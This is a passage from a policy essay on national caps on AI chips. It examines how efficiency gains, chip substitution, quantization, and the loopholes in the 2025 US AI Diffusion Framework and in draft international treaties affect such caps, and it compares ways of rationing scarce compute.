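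Suppose a country has 50,000 H100s when the cap begins. The next table shows what replacing them would add, using the specifications given earlier for the B200. It treats the H20 as having a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth compared with the H100's 3.35:

| What the cap limits | Chips the country ends up with | Total arithmetic | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
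| Everything, with no replacement | 50,000 H100s | 1 | 1 |
| Number of chips | 50,000 B200s | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Total TPP | 22,000 B200s | 1 | 1.05 |
| Total TPP | 300,000 H20s | 1 | 7.2 |

A cap on TPP looks much tighter than a cap on the number of chips, but owners could still generate more tokens under it if they can switch to chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory. In the idealized example of the 70-billion-parameter model, six H20s replacing one H100 would generate about twice as many tokens when each user has 2,000 tokens of text, and about six times as many when each has 32,000. They would add no capacity for prefill, which depends on arithmetic, and would need more space and networking.

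New chips can also outperform older ones by more than the difference in their specifications. The GB200 has an 11-fold advantage over the H100 on DeepSeek R1, and the advantage is still four- to fivefold per unit of TPP.

A government can close the gap by limiting memory as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (2026) rule for H200-class sales to China limits both a chip's TPP and its memory bandwidth. But the Institute for Progress points out that per-chip limits matter less when buyers can link many chips together. To limit a country's total capacity, a government has to cap the whole stock of chips.

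#### The American rule of January 2025

The United States nearly introduced national caps in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) largely exempted 18 allies and partners, kept the existing restrictions on China, and allocated each country in between 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, equates that to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs.

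Several provisions would have left far more room than the headline number suggests:

- Chips that failed or left the country through resale stopped counting, so owners could replace them with newer ones.
- The bureau counted exports only from the rule's effective date, which exempted chips already in the country.
- A country could double its allocation by giving the United States security assurances.
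- Each buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Thirty such buyers could have imported more in a year than the entire national allocation.
- An approved data centre company could have up to 5.06 billion TPP in one country by 2027, equal to about 320,000 H100s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that company allocations were separate from national ones. A country with one large approved company could therefore have had several times its national allocation.

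The exemption for existing chips would also have given owners more reason to improve the software on hardware they might otherwise have retired. A country that already had 20,000 H100s could have reached 70,000, but only if the owners kept the old ones running.

Users could have avoided much of the remaining burden by buying AI services from abroad, because the rule placed no new limits on access through apps and APIs. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, SemiAnalysis expected companies to build more data centres in exempt countries, so the caps might not have reduced total chip shipments much. The Semiconductor Industry Association still objected in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the quotas covered many mainstream computing products regardless of use. Scientific computing might then have had to share an allocation with chatbots.

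The caps produced no evidence on how operators adapt. According to Chatham House, President Trump scrapped the rule in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, still contained the rule's instructions for countries with a TPP allocation.

#### The draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. The draft treaty published with it doesn't cap the total number of chips. Its notes favour continued chip production under international monitoring, because AI has valuable uses outside research and development. A ban on new AI chips is their fallback if monitoring proves infeasible.

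Under that fallback, the stock would shrink. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 59% would be left after five years, and those would need to become 1.7 times as efficient to keep output constant.

Under a related draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²², but companies could continue to run existing models (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

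These limits would affect the gains available from smaller models. The distillation example from earlier compares with them as follows:

| Training run | Operations | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Existing 8-billion-parameter student, trained on 100 billion tokens of answers | 5 × 10²¹ | Allowed without approval |
| New student, trained on 15 trillion tokens | 7 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
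| New 70-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

Operators could therefore keep distilling existing models, but they couldn't train better large models to distill from. The draft also restricts research into new model designs, which would slow gains such as attention methods that need less compute. Better batching and caching would probably remain legal, because they don't change a model's parameters. Demand might also grow more slowly if more capable models stopped appearing.

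### Two readings for policy

Efficiency makes a cap less of a burden for everyone who uses AI for permitted purposes. An ordinary fleet with a slack of 2.3 could more than double the translation or medical paperwork it handles without adding a chip. Governments might then find a cap easier to adopt and keep, especially if its purpose is to slow the training of new models.

The same improvement lets restricted uses run on fewer chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total. GLM-5 needs 1,488 GB at 16 bits, so it would require a monitored cluster. Quantized to 8 bits, it needs 744 GB and could run on a cluster below the monitoring threshold.

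The problem would be worse for training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to lower it from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They therefore want to restrict research on AI algorithms as well as chips, though they concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

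Inference gains are connected to training gains, though the two aren't the same. Somala points out that reasoning models write training data for their successors and that AI agents can run research experiments. A company that serves its models twice as efficiently can do more of both on the same chips, even under a cap intended to slow AI development.

How much these effects matter depends on the purpose of the cap. If a government wants to prevent very large training runs, most efficiency gains in serving customers do little harm, and they ease the cap's economic burden. If it wants to limit the total amount of AI work, it has to lower the cap each time efficiency improves, which cancels the relief. A cap on chips is a poor way to stop a few harmful uses of an existing model, because those uses may need very few chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a model capable of causing a catastrophe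 through inference alone would require more invasive controls. Chatham House recommends controlling access to models and checking cloud customers alongside limits on hardware.

### Who loses first when the slack runs out

Free users are the obvious group to limit first, because they bring in little or no money. Anthropic's tighter limits of March 2026 also covered subscribers. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so their heavier use takes up chip time without increasing revenue.

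Operators can keep running low-value bulk work for longer than its low price would lead you to expect, because they can run it at night, when demand is low. They have to drop it only when those hours are full too. They will probably keep offering fast service only if its higher price covers the extra chip time it takes.

Research may be one of the last things AI companies cut under a chip cap. Even while Anthropic was limiting its customers' usage, it spent most of its computing budget on things other than serving them. A cap that applied to all competitors could weaken the race to train larger models, but it would also make research into efficiency more valuable.

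#### Rationing by price or by rule

Suppose an operator has 100 chip-hours to sell and customers want 150. The table compares three ways to divide them:

| Use | Chip-hours wanted | Most that users would pay per chip-hour | Highest price first | Equal cuts | Hospitals first, then price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding for companies | 60 | $6.00 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Fast service | 20 | $5.00 | 20 | 13 | 20 |
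| Bulk summaries | 20 | $2.00 | 20 | 13 | 0 |
| Hospital records | 20 | $1.50 | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| Free chat | 30 | $0.50 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total value to users | | | $500 | $363 | $490 |

Price rationing gives the highest total value, measured by what users would pay. But a hospital with a small budget loses its service to a company that wants cheap summaries, even if patients would benefit more than the company. Equal cuts give every user a little protection but reduce the total value by 27%. Reserving chips for hospitals and selling the rest reduces it by only 2%, although someone has to decide which users deserve a reservation and check how they use it.

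Higher prices also encourage efficiency and benefit chip owners. The median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, even though newer chips were available.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China rations chips by the buyer's nationality. Exporters must certify that their sales won't reduce the supply of chips to customers in the United States, and they can ship China at most half as many of each chip as they have sold in the United States. A Chinese buyer can therefore lose chips to an American buyer even if it would pay more.

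Rules can also discourage savings. If a government bases each company's allocation on its past use, a company that learns to manage with fewer chips may receive fewer the next year. Letting companies sell any allocation they don't need would give them a reason to keep saving.
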